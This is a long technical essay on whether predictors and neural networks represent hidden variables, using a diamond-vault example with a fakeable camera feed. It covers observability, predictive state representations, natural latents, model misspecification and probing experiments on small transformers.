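A fact can pass the test and still be uncertain given the predictor's state. The coin under the pedestal shows heads with probability 1/2 in each of the three states, so its vector is (½, ½, ½), which is half of **1** and lies in the subspace. The predictor's state therefore determines the probability of heads, which is always 50%. Passing the test shows only that the predictor's state retains all the information the past contains about the fact.

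The test also applies only to facts that the hidden state describes. The three states of the vault do not include whether the alarm's battery is flat. To test that fact, we have to split each state into two versions, one with a flat battery and one with a charged battery. The frames are the same in both versions, so every vector in the observable subspace has equal entries for them, and the question about the battery fails the test.

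### Where the test comes from

Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied a four-state chain in which an observer sees only whether the state is among the first two or the last two. They found that, except in some special cases, the probabilities of eight words of at most four symbols determine the probabilities of all longer words. Their proof uses a recurrence that computes a long word's probability from the probabilities of shorter words, much as the search above builds long words from short ones.

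Engineers call this test observability, a concept IEEE traces to Rudolf Kalman in 1960. In Kalman's setting, a fixed matrix updates a system's state at each step, and sensors measure certain combinations of the state variables. To apply the test, engineers multiply the sensor matrix by successive powers of the system matrix and stack the results. If the stacked matrix has full rank, the measurements determine the state.

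With a hidden Markov model, the result of the test can depend on which predictions go into the stack. Grigoletto and Ticozzi separate the probabilities of single observations at each future time from the joint probabilities of whole sequences, and show that the joint probabilities can distinguish more beliefs. Suppose a coin is either fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and the last two are equally likely. Each future toss then has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, whether or not the coin is fair, so predictions for separate tosses can't determine whether it is fair. Predictions for sequences can, because two heads in a row have a probability of 1/4 if the coin is fair and 1/2 if it isn't. Only a fair coin can land heads and then tails, so the probability that the coin is fair is four times the predicted probability of that pair. A language model gives joint probabilities, because multiplying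 its successive next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage.

Observability is also weaker for a hidden Markov model than in Kalman's sense. His measurements determine the state itself, but here the predictions determine only the belief state, which can leave the hidden state uncertain even in the Zero-One-Random process, where every question passes the test.

Predictive state representations replace the hidden state with a list of predictions. A table of all such predictions has a row for every past and a column for every possible future, and each cell holds the conditional probability of that future given that past. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) picks out a set of independent columns, called the core tests, whose linear combinations give all the others. For the vault, with pasts that start from the alarm reading, two columns are enough. The row for "alarm,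 diamond" is identical to the row for "silence, diamond", and nothing in the table corresponds to the diamond. Since the table contains only observable events, one can in principle estimate its rank from data without positing a hidden model. Someone still has to supply the hidden states and the vector v to ask about the diamond.

### What an occasional audit changes

Suppose that, with probability q, an independent auditor inspects the vault once after the first frame and truthfully reports whether the diamond is there. The predictor has to forecast this report along with the feed. The guard in the previous section corresponds to q = 0.001.

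The outcome vector of the report "present" is (q, 0, 0), because the report is possible only in the first state, where it has probability q. If q is above zero, dividing by q gives (1, 0, 0), which is the vector for the question about the diamond. The question therefore lies in the observable subspace, which is why even rare visits by the guard made the alarm worth remembering. If q = 0, the outcome vector is zero and the question fails the test, as before.

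How much would a predictor lose by forgetting? After any diamond frame, a predictor that has forgotten the alarm would forecast that an audit, if it happens, finds the diamond with probability 94.7%, instead of 50% after an alarm or 99.4% after silence. When the audit happens, the wrong forecast costs an average of 1.16 extra bits of log loss in the first case and 0.05 in the second. An alarm with a diamond frame occurs in 9% of episodes and silence with a diamond frame in 86%, so the average cost is

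q × (0.09 × 1.16 + 0.86 × 0.05) ≈ 0.148q bits per episode.

This is q times I(X;Z|S), where I(X;Z|S) is the information about the diamond that a minimal predictor of the feed alone would discard. The factor q appears because each audit recovers the full value of the memory, but only a fraction q of episodes has an audit.

| Chance of an audit, q | Does the question pass? | Cost of forgetting the alarm, in bits per episode | Audits after an alarm and a diamond frame, per million episodes |
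|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.148 | 90,000 |
| 0.1 | yes | 0.0148 | 9,000 |
| 0.001 | yes | 0.000148 | 90 |
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.001, forgetting the alarm increases expected log loss by about as much as forecasting one toss of a fair coin at 50.7% instead of 50%. Training on log loss rewards remembering the alarm only very weakly, and a network with limited capacity or a limited training run may well reduce its loss more by learning something else.

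Rare audits also make the answer harder to extract from a slightly inaccurate predictor. The probability that the diamond is there equals the predicted probability of the report "present" divided by q, so at q = 0.001, an error of 0.0001 in the prediction becomes an error of 0.1 in the answer. Similar belief vectors always lead to similar predictions, as Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) note in *Transformers learn factored representations*, but very different beliefs can also lead to similar predictions. Here the two beliefs put the diamond's presence at 50% and 99.4%, while their predictions for the report differ by less than 0.0005.

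The auditor needn't be perfect. If the report is wrong one time in ten, the outcome vector of "present" is q(0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Subtracting 0.1q times **1** leaves 0.8q times (1, 0, 0), so the question still passes, though the loss from forgetting drops to about 0.054q bits. An auditor who can be deceived in the same way as the camera doesn't help. For example, if the auditor looks at the feed instead of the vault, the outcome vector of "present" is (q, 0, q), which was already in the subspace. The new observations need to distinguish an honest camera with a diamond from a fake feed without one. Adding many more cameras would not achieve that if the thief can fake them all.

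### Facts that show only if someone acts

So far the predictor has not influenced what it observes. Littman and colleagues let somebody choose an action at each step, and ask for the probability of a sequence of observations given certain actions. The algebra stays the same, with a matrix T(a,x) for each pair of action a and observation x.

The main example has five positions in a row. One action, float, moves the system left or right at random. The other, reset, sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that resetting a system already at the right-hand end produces a 1. If the only future action is float, every future observation is certain to be 0, and the observable subspace has one dimension. An observer who has just pressed reset knows exactly where the system is, but a minimal predictor need not store that position. If future actions can also include reset,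 the search finds five independent tests in the same system, and every question about the position passes.

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends causal states to processes with inputs of this kind. A past records inputs as well as outputs, and two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every sequence of future inputs. Suppose that opening the vault is one of the inputs. The observation "present" after opening has the outcome vector (1, 0, 0), with no factor of q, because the forecast is conditional on somebody opening the door. The alarm and the silence then lead to different causal states, so an optimal predictor must track the diamond's status even if nobody ever opens the vault.

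Allowing actions doesn't bring every hidden fact into the subspace. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) states the key idea of the approach: knowing the expected outcomes of all possible tests means knowing everything about the state. This is true if "the state" means whatever affects future observations, but rewards can depend on more than that. Baisero and Amato (2021) give an example in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picks up a load at one end and drops it at the other. It observes roughly where it is, but not whether it is carrying anything. The model has ten hidden states, but its observable subspace has only five dimensions, because no action ever produces an observation that depends on the load. The reward does depend on the load, since the agent earns 1 for loading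 when empty and 1 for unloading when full.

The rewards therefore lie outside the subspace, and the nearest vector inside it assigns a reward of one half at either end, whether or not the agent is loaded. An agent that maximises this approximation walks to one end and stays there. It averaged 0.6 on the real task, against 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for random moves. Baisero and Amato applied the same test to 63 standard problems and found that the observations do not fix the rewards in 8 of them. They remedy this by requiring the state to predict expected rewards as well as observations, which amounts to starting the search with the reward vectors in the list beside **1**.

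The definition of causal states for inputs covers every possible action, but a trained predictor is scored only on actions that occur in its training data. If people open the vault in a random fraction q of episodes, forgetting the alarm again raises the loss by 0.148q bits. If they never open it, training does not penalize wrong forecasts of what opening would reveal.

How people choose their actions also matters. Suppose guards open the vault only after an alarm. A predictor that keeps no record of the alarm can still infer it when somebody opens the door, and correctly forecast a 50% chance of finding the diamond. Its accuracy on the training data is no lower, however often the guards come. But if a visitor opens the vault after a night with no alarm, the predictor will still forecast 50%, when the correct probability is 99.4%.

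## Why identical predictions allow different hidden variables

So far, every probability that the diamond is in the vault has come from a supplied table of hidden states. With that table, calculating the probability after an alarm is an inference problem, which Bayes' rule solves. A network trained on the feed doesn't get the table, so it would first have to learn how the diamond relates to the alarm and the frames. This is the identification problem, and even unlimited observations may not solve it.

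### Two vaults with the same feed

In the original example, the theft world, a fake feed means that the diamond is gone. The prank world is identical, including the 5% chance that the feed is fake, except that whoever fakes the feed does it as a prank and leaves the diamond where it is. Every sequence of alarm readings and frames therefore has the same probability in both worlds, so the same predictor is ideal for both.

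| Observed so far | Next frame shows a diamond, in either world | Diamond is there, theft world | Diamond is there, prank world |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 97.3% | 48.6% | 97.3% |
| silence | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| alarm, then a diamond frame | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| silence, then a diamond frame | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

In the prank world, the diamond is there exactly when the feed shows it. The question "Is the diamond there?" then has the vector (1, 0, 1), which lies in the observable subspace, so the question passes the test it fails in the theft world. The two worlds have the same matrices and differ only in this vector, and no frame or alarm reading contains any information about it.

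A Bayesian observer can't learn which of the two worlds she is in. Suppose she starts out thinking them equally likely. To update, she multiplies each world's probability by the probability of her observations in that world, which is always the same for both. After a million nights she still considers the worlds equally likely, and after an alarm and a diamond frame she puts the chance that the diamond is there at 75%. With enough data, people who start with different opinions usually come to agree, but here their opinions about the two worlds never change.

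There are more than two candidates. If fakers take the diamond some of the time, the probability that it is still there after an alarm and a diamond frame can be anything from 50% to 100%. It can even be zero, because nothing in the frames proves that any camera is ever honest, which was also an assumption in the table.

An audit would help distinguish the theft world from the prank world, because it is a new kind of observation. In the theft world, one audit in twenty would find the diamond missing while the feed still shows it. A single such finding would rule out the prank world.

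### Hidden variables that two models must share

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that theories can agree on every testable prediction and still differ completely in their internal structure. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when the structure must still correspond. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment. They agree on the probabilities of everything in two parts of the observations, O₁ and O₂, but each explains them with different latent variables (hidden variables posited by a model). Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be.

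The explanation uses two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A latent variable Λ mediates between O₁ and O₂ if they are independent given Λ, that is, if I(O₁;O₂|Λ) = 0. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once you know the bias, seeing one roll doesn't help you predict another. A variable Λ′ is redundant if O₁ and O₂ each determine it on their own, so that H(Λ′|O₁) = H(Λ′|O₂) = 0. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph if you can identify the colour from any one patch.

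Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Λ mediates between O₁ and O₂, and Λ′ is redundant, so Λ′ = f₁(O₁) = f₂(O₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of Λ, O₁ and O₂ are independent, so f₁(O₁) and f₂(O₂) are too. Since these are also always equal, they must be constant, because independent variables that could vary would sometimes disagree. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

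A natural latent is a latent variable that both mediates and is redundant. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, the theorem implies that hers is a function of his. If both are natural, each is a function of the other.

Alice can't get this guarantee from a condition weaker than redundancy. Bob can use O₁ itself as his latent variable, because O₁ trivially mediates. Once he knows O₁, it gives no further information about O₂. If Alice's latent variable must be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of O₁ alone. Bob could equally have chosen O₂, so her variable must also be a function of O₂ alone, which makes it redundant. A comment on the online version of *Natural Latents* points out that this step requires the guarantee to cover every possible Bob. If Alice knew something about how Bob builds his models, she might be able to count on more.

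The theorem also tolerates errors. Wentworth and Lorell show this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an alternative proof of the theorem using information theory. For two parts, the chain rule for mutual information gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;O₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|O₁),

I(Λ′;O₁|Λ) ≤ I(O₁;O₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|O₂),

and putting the second line into the first gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(O₁;O₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|O₁) + H(Λ′|O₂).

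Given Λ, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the sum of three errors: how far Λ falls short of mediating between the two parts of the observations, and how far each part falls short of determining Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is nearly redundant because the second batch almost always has the same one. The exception is when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a prior probability of about 0.06 and leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the first median, so the average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound includes this error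 twice, so it guarantees that the bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two error terms is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

### Why the diamond is not a natural latent

In the vault example, let O₁ be the alarm reading and the first frame of the feed, and let O₂ be the rest of the feed. Whether the feed shows a diamond or an empty vault is then an exact natural latent. Either O₁ or O₂ determines it, and once it is known, O₁ and O₂ are independent because O₂ is certain. Any latent variable that is used to predict the feed and mediates between O₁ and O₂ must therefore determine what the feed shows.

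In the theft world, the diamond fails the redundancy condition. The alarm and the first frame leave 0.134 bits of uncertainty about it, and the rest of the feed leaves 0.283. These errors add up to 0.417 bits, so the theorem allows a mediator to leave that much uncertainty about the diamond. The diamond's total uncertainty is only 0.469 bits, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing here. If Bob tracks only what the feed shows, he has a valid mediator but is still missing 0.283 bits about the diamond.

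In the prank world, the diamond satisfies both conditions, because it is there exactly when the feed shows it. If Alice believes in the prank world, her variable "the diamond is there" is natural and has a guaranteed counterpart in Bob's model. But if Bob believes in the theft world, that counterpart is "the feed shows a diamond", which Bob doesn't regard as proof that the diamond is there. The theorem's "translation" matches variables by how they relate to the observations, and doesn't guarantee that either variable tracks the actual diamond.

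The theorem applies to optimal predictors because an optimal predictor's state mediates between past and future. That state therefore determines every variable that can be determined from the past alone and also from the future alone. The causal state isn't always such a variable, because the future may not determine it, as in the process where every 0 is followed by a 1. An optimal predictor must still store the causal state, but Bob isn't limited to the past, so he could use the future itself as his latent variable.

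The guarantee applies only if both latent variables mediate, which equal predictions don't ensure. Bob might store one huge table of joint probabilities for O₁ and O₂ and have no meaningful latent variable. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide up the observations. An exact natural latent exists only if f₁(O₁) = f₂(O₂) with certainty and this shared value accounts for all the dependence between O₁ and O₂. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate, such as the temperature of a gas, which can be estimated very precisely, but not perfectly, from any sizeable chunk of the gas.

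### Concepts in a next-token predictor

The architecture of language models allows a more specific result. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that discrete concepts such as topic, tense or sentiment generate both a context and its next token, and that the context and token are independent given those concepts. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the concepts mediate between the context and the next token.

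A language model's last layer turns the context into a list of numbers, f. Each token y has a list of output weights, g(y), and the model gives y a probability proportional to exp(f·g(y)). For any two tokens, therefore,

log [P(y₁ | context) / P(y₀ | context)] = f·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

If f has 4,096 entries, the log-odds of 4,096 tokens against one reference token determine f, provided the weight differences are linearly independent. Liu and colleagues call this mild requirement the diversity condition. Without it, f could vary in directions that have no effect on any prediction. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that even a model with optimal token predictions can have a state that varies in such directions.

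The next step brings in the concepts. Let c be one full combination of concept values. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | context) = P(c | context) P(y | c) / P(c | context, y).

Liu and colleagues take logarithms, average over c with the weights P(c | y), and subtract the result for the reference token. One of the resulting terms does not depend on the context. Another, from the denominator, should vanish if the text almost fixes the concepts and two further conditions hold. What remains is

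f ≈ A [log P(c | context)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log-probabilities of all combinations of concepts, and the matrix A and the constants b are the same for every context. The last layer would thus be a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the concepts.

The two further conditions are harder to accept than diversity. First, the reference tokens, taken alone, must give nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. Second, swapping one reference token for another must hardly change any log P(c | context, y). The first condition fails for the concept "English or French" with the tokens "the" and "le", because either token alone nearly determines the language. The second is a more serious problem, because by Bayes' rule it requires the odds between two reference tokens to be nearly the same for every combination of concepts. Since those odds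 determine f, f would then hardly depend on the concepts. Liu and colleagues intend the condition only for combinations relevant to the text, but the sum in their proof runs over all combinations. They also state an exact version for text that fixes the concepts with certainty, but its formula contains the logarithm of zero for every combination the text rules out. They concede that the first condition is difficult to verify rigorously and that their analysis covers only the last layer.

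Much of the support therefore has to come from experiments. In simulations with three hidden binary variables, linear classifiers predicted those variables more accurately from a network's features as the number of observed variables grew, as the theory predicts. For real language models, Liu and colleagues used sets of word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" or "April" and "avril", for 27 concepts. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the two words' representations and separately trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier's weights aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with those for the other 26. The alignment held when they computed the differences on one half of the pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels served as a baseline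 for chance.

Even if the theorem holds exactly, recovery "up to a linear map" is limited. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) calls it weak identifiability, whereas strong identifiability leaves only the order, scale and offset of the variables undetermined. If two concepts have log-probabilities u and v, a representation that stores u + v and u − v contains both, but nothing in it marks u and v as the right quantities to extract. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to undo the mixing without labels and call the problem ill-posed, because many decompositions fit the same representations. They also assume that only a few concepts are active in any context. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) likewise uses a sparsity requirement to prove that concepts can be recovered individually.

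Neither the observations nor the probabilities of the hidden states show whether the vault contains the diamond. After an alarm and a frame showing the diamond, the vault is equally likely to be in either of two hidden states, so the observations don't determine which one it is in. Even someone who recovered the probabilities of all three hidden states perfectly couldn't tell whether the third state has a diamond in it, because those probabilities are the same in the theft world and the prank world. Liu and colleagues think that language models learn the compressed picture of the world that people put into text, not the world itself.

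### Models that fit well for the wrong reason

So far the predictor has had the right probabilities. Real models are usually wrong somewhere, and Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, argues that this makes their latent variables even less trustworthy than their predictions. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution, and misspecified if none does. For well-specified models, he says, fitting the observations recovers the right parameters in the long run, subject to technical conditions. (The vault is a reminder that those conditions matter. A model with one parameter for how often fakers take the diamond is well-specified, and no amount of the feed will reveal that parameter.)

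His simplest example of misspecification is a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve. If the curve is y = x² and the data cover x from 0 to 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 1/6. For data from 1 to 2, the best slope is 3. More data from the same range won't change either slope, and the curve has no single "true" slope.

The problem is worse when the quantity of interest is real but hidden. Economists infer what people value from what they buy, using a model in which a hidden utility sits between a customer's circumstances and the purchase. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the data don't include the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the preference to another variable that correlates with warm weather, assign more uncertainty to people's utilities, or put the utilities of different drinks closer together so that chance can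 explain more of the choices. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all these effects in practice. The model can still predict sales well while the variable labeled "utility" is systematically wrong about what customers want. The error causes problems when someone uses the inferred utilities in a new situation, such as predicting how bidders in timber auctions would behave under different rules.

Steinhardt proposes to fix this by requiring good predictions in many situations that could have arisen, as well as in the one that produced the data. The model must then be right about any aspect of a hidden variable that would show in at least one of those situations. For the vault, it would have to predict what someone would find on opening the door. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train for this, since nobody observes the situations that didn't arise.

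Some readers of the essay doubted that misspecification is the real cause. One replied that a capable learner wouldn't keep using a straight line, but would try other curves and soon settle on the quadratic. That seems right for the line, and suggests that this part of the problem shrinks as models become more flexible. Another reader argued that the problem is the data, because even a well-specified model goes wrong with too little of it, and plentiful data may still not be rich enough to identify the hidden variables. The reader thought this second problem arises only with misspecified models, but the vault example shows that it can also arise with well-specified ones. Someone who considers both the theft world and the prank world has the true one among their hypotheses, but can't tell which it is, however long they watch the feed. A more flexible model wouldn't help, because nothing they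 observe depends on the diamond.

### Do simplicity and convergence settle the choice?

One could object that real learners favour simple models rather than picking at random among all those that fit, and that the simple ones may have the right hidden variables.

But a preference for simplicity can favor the wrong world. The prank world is arguably simpler, because a single variable covers both the diamond and the picture of it. Suppose its description is three bits shorter, and a learner halves a world's prior probability for each extra bit. The learner then starts with odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the prank world. On every night with an alarm and a diamond frame, the learner puts the chance that the diamond is there at about 94%, even if the theft world is the true one and the correct figure is 50%.

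The reply is stronger for a learner with broad experience. People who fake vault cameras generally want what is in the vault, and a model trained on the outcomes of many other burglaries has evidence of this. The two worlds then no longer predict the same observations overall, at least if this vault resembles the others. Assuming that it does is again a preference for simplicity, though a much more reasonable one. If the reply succeeds, I think it will be mostly because of richer observations and much less because of simplicity by itself.

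There is also evidence that learners' concepts do converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would hardly be possible if they didn't already divide the world into much the same categories as their parents do. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and engineers can often merge parts of different networks successfully. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is largely the default, and suggest that natural latents are part of the reason. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. They offer this argument as an intuition and don't prove any results about training.

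All of this is evidence about learners. It may well be good evidence for colours, temperatures and bicycles, which leave traces everywhere, but it is much weaker for a fact like the diamond's presence. If a hundred networks trained on the vault's feed all converged on one variable, the theorem suggests that variable would be what the feed shows, and their agreement would be no reason to think the diamond was still there.

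## What trained networks keep of hidden variables: controlled experiments

Researchers can study whether training produces networks that store little more than the causal state or networks that keep much more of the past. To do this, they generate the training data themselves, so they know the hidden state behind every token and can calculate the correct belief about it. Most of their experiments use hidden variables that a network needs for its predictions. Only a few include variables it doesn't need, like the alarm in the vault once the first frame has arrived.

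### Hidden states that the predictions depend on

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. Different token sequences lead to infinitely many different beliefs about the hidden state, and these beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear probe on the network's last layer reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence and refitted the probe, its outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe was not simply flexible enough to fit any shape.

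An accurate predictor of Mess3 has to determine these beliefs in some form. In the version that Riechers and colleagues use, each hidden state produces its own most likely token with probability 0.77 and each of the other two with probability 0.11. The predicted probability of the first token is therefore about 0.11 + 0.66 × P(first state), and the same holds for the other two, so the whole belief can be calculated from the next-token probabilities. The experiment added evidence about the form the beliefs take inside the network, by showing that a weighted sum of activations recovers them.

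Shai and colleagues used another process to test whether a network also keeps distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction. The Random-Random-XOR process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. If an observer knows that the first bit of a group has just appeared, its value doesn't help predict the second bit, but the third bit depends on it. The process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same next-token prediction.

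Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of belief states in the network's representation with the correct distances, and found an R² of 0.95. Distances between next-token predictions explained the network's geometry much less well, with an R² of 0.31, so the network had kept more information than it needed to predict the next token.

The probe succeeded only when it read all the layers together. The last layer alone did not represent the full set of beliefs, presumably because the network needs only the next-token probabilities by that point. Probing only the last layer would therefore have underestimated what the network represented.

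### Which of several equivalent descriptions a network adopts

Riechers and colleagues tested which hidden model a network's activations resemble when several models generate the same tokens with the same probabilities. Besides Mess3, they used processes whose smallest model is not a hidden Markov model. In those models, the formula b T(w) **1** still gives the probabilities of words, but the entries of b need not be probabilities of hidden states.

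The smallest model of one such process, called Bloch Walk, corresponds to a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. No finite quantum system is enough to model another, called the Moon process. A hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate either process. Both processes emit ordinary tokens and the networks ran on ordinary computers, so "quantum" describes only the mathematics of the model.

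The experimenters trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which read one token at a time and carry a single state forward. A linear probe then read the belief vectors from all layers together. For every pair of pasts, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two belief vectors, once for the correct beliefs and once for the probe's output. They repeated the procedure with an ordinary Markov model that approximates the process from its last three tokens. These are the results for transformers and for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network:

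| Process | Smallest model | R² for the smallest model's beliefs | R² for the three-token approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | three hidden states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | one qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | three dimensions, neither classical nor quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The other recurrent networks gave similar results. The same probe did poorly on untrained networks. For Bloch Walk, the fit to the smallest model improved as the prediction loss fell, but the fit to the approximation stayed poor throughout training.

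The low scores in the last column support only a narrow conclusion. For Bloch Walk, the approximation has 64 states, one for each possible combination of the last three tokens, and after three tokens it always assigns probability 1 to a single state. A low score means no weighted sum of activations identifies the exact combination, but the network might still represent each of the three tokens separately.

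The high scores are more informative. Riechers and colleagues stress that beliefs in the smallest model depend only on the probabilities of the tokens. Representing the extra states of a larger model that generates the same tokens therefore wouldn't help a network predict them. For the same reason, a network trained on the theft world should end up like one trained on the prank world, apart from randomness in training.

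Riechers and colleagues conclude that networks consistently discover the most compact representation available. Their probes show that this representation is present, but not that the networks represent nothing else. The beliefs about Bloch Walk occupy only two dimensions of the 256 activations, so the probe could fit well even if the other dimensions carried more information.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions a network uses. They ran five small hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token, so the data didn't mark the five parts. A complete description can use either a separate belief about each process, which takes 10 dimensions, or one joint belief about all five, which takes 242. After training, about 10 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations, and the results were similar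 in networks wide enough for the joint description.

The experimenters also made the processes depend on each other, so that separate beliefs about each process were no longer enough for optimal prediction. The networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later. This suggests that training favors descriptions with fewer dimensions, so it might also discard facts not needed for prediction. However, the remaining 5% of the variance could easily encode a single bit, such as whether an alarm has sounded.

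None of these probes can show that a network uses the beliefs it represents. To test whether one does, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained a transformer on tokens from two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about both agents' hidden states with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, and the network's next-token probabilities moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. This indicates that the network uses the beliefs in this example, although they report that the intervention did not work well for every process.

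They also prove that one can describe any process with two streams of tokens as two agents in a feedback loop. Finding separate beliefs about two agents in a network's activations therefore does not prove that two agents produced the data.

### A variable hidden in ordinary text

All of these processes are far simpler than language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got closer to language by hiding a known variable in the output of a language model. The variable has eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, it stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states, so it spends 20 tokens in a state on average.

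Jerpelea added one of eight directions to the activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B while it wrote ordinary documents, choosing the direction according to the variable's current state. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many separate features. Jerpelea selected eight features that had nearly perpendicular directions and did not occur together in normal text. The additions slightly changed Gemma's next-word probabilities, but the documents still looked natural.

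A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict this text by training on about 102 million tokens of it, without ever seeing the states. It was compared with an ideal observer who knows the rules of the ring and exactly how each direction changes Gemma's token probabilities, and who updates its belief by Bayes' rule at every token. To make this calculation exact, Jerpelea recomputed Gemma's stored activations at each step, so that earlier additions could affect later tokens only through the visible text.

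The best linear probe of the new network matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state the probe weighted most heavily was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and an expected 12.5% for random guessing.

Most of the network's score does not depend on having learned the ring. Jerpelea trained a control network on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. On the same test documents, a probe of this network reached an R² of 0.41 and found the true state about 52% of the time. Both networks had learned to recognise the eight directions, which is enough to identify a state after enough tokens in it. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference in R² to the first network having learned which states follow which. In support of this, the difference disappeared in the part of each document before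 the variable first moved, where having learned the order of states can't help.

Another control network learned from text with no added directions. A probe of it matched the ideal observer's beliefs poorly but still identified the true state more often than chance. The variable was absent from the network's training data, but the eight features occur in normal language, and the probe could pick up traces of them. A probe that beats chance is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned about the variable itself.

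The network trained on the ring represented the ring itself. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each of the eight states, using only tokens from before the variable's first move. Without this restriction, traces of the previous state would have made the averages for neighbouring states more similar, which would have been enough to produce a ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true arrangement fitted these averages best. In both control networks, it ranked somewhere in the middle.

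The planted variable has a small but steady effect on the tokens. Jerpelea estimates that each token carries 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence about the state. In the vault with one audit per thousand episodes, remembering the alarm saves only about 0.00015 bits per episode. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that language models track hidden variables that constantly influence the text, but it gives little evidence about whether they track a fact that matters as rarely as the alarm. Jerpelea also tried only one teacher model and one set of directions, and did not intervene on the new network's activations to test whether it uses the beliefs.

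### Information that the loss does not reward

Suppose a network reads numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. The count, average and variance of the numbers so far are enough to predict the later ones as well as possible, so the network can discard the individual values.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, trained small transformers on sequences of this kind, with a new mean and spread for each sequence. They then used a probe to estimate all ten numbers from the activations at the tenth. The probe recovered the tenth number perfectly, but its estimates of the other nine were noisy, even though the activations had 128 dimensions, ample room for ten numbers.

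The probe was bound to have some success with the earlier numbers, because with the parameters that Zhang and colleagues chose, the average of the ten numbers is enough to estimate any one of them with an R² of 0.55. The noise in the probe's estimates suggests that, at this position, the network had mostly kept the summary and dropped the individual numbers.

The same experiment also contains evidence of the opposite. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this network would minimize its loss by predicting the mean of the numbers so far. The spread doesn't affect that prediction, but their probes could also read it from the network. They take this as evidence that the network infers a full set of sufficient statistics, but it also means that the network stored something that never lowered its loss. Training may not fully explain this, because even an attention layer with random weights averages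 functions of earlier tokens, so a probe might find the spread in an untrained network too.

Their result for hidden Markov models with four states was mixed. A probe on the activations at the current token identified the most probable next state with 90.8% accuracy. One token later, the network needs an updated belief about the state, and a probe for the old belief averaged 66.6% accuracy, with large differences between training runs. The old belief had become harder to read but had not disappeared, though some of the remaining accuracy must come from its similarity to the new one.

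Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks to estimate how much reward would follow each action. In one task, an agent walks down a long corridor to a fork and has to remember from its first observation which way the treasure lies. In another, it climbs a mountain with only noisy readings of its altitude. The experimenters also added variables that drift at random and have no influence on the reward, and gave the agent a noisy reading of each one at every step.

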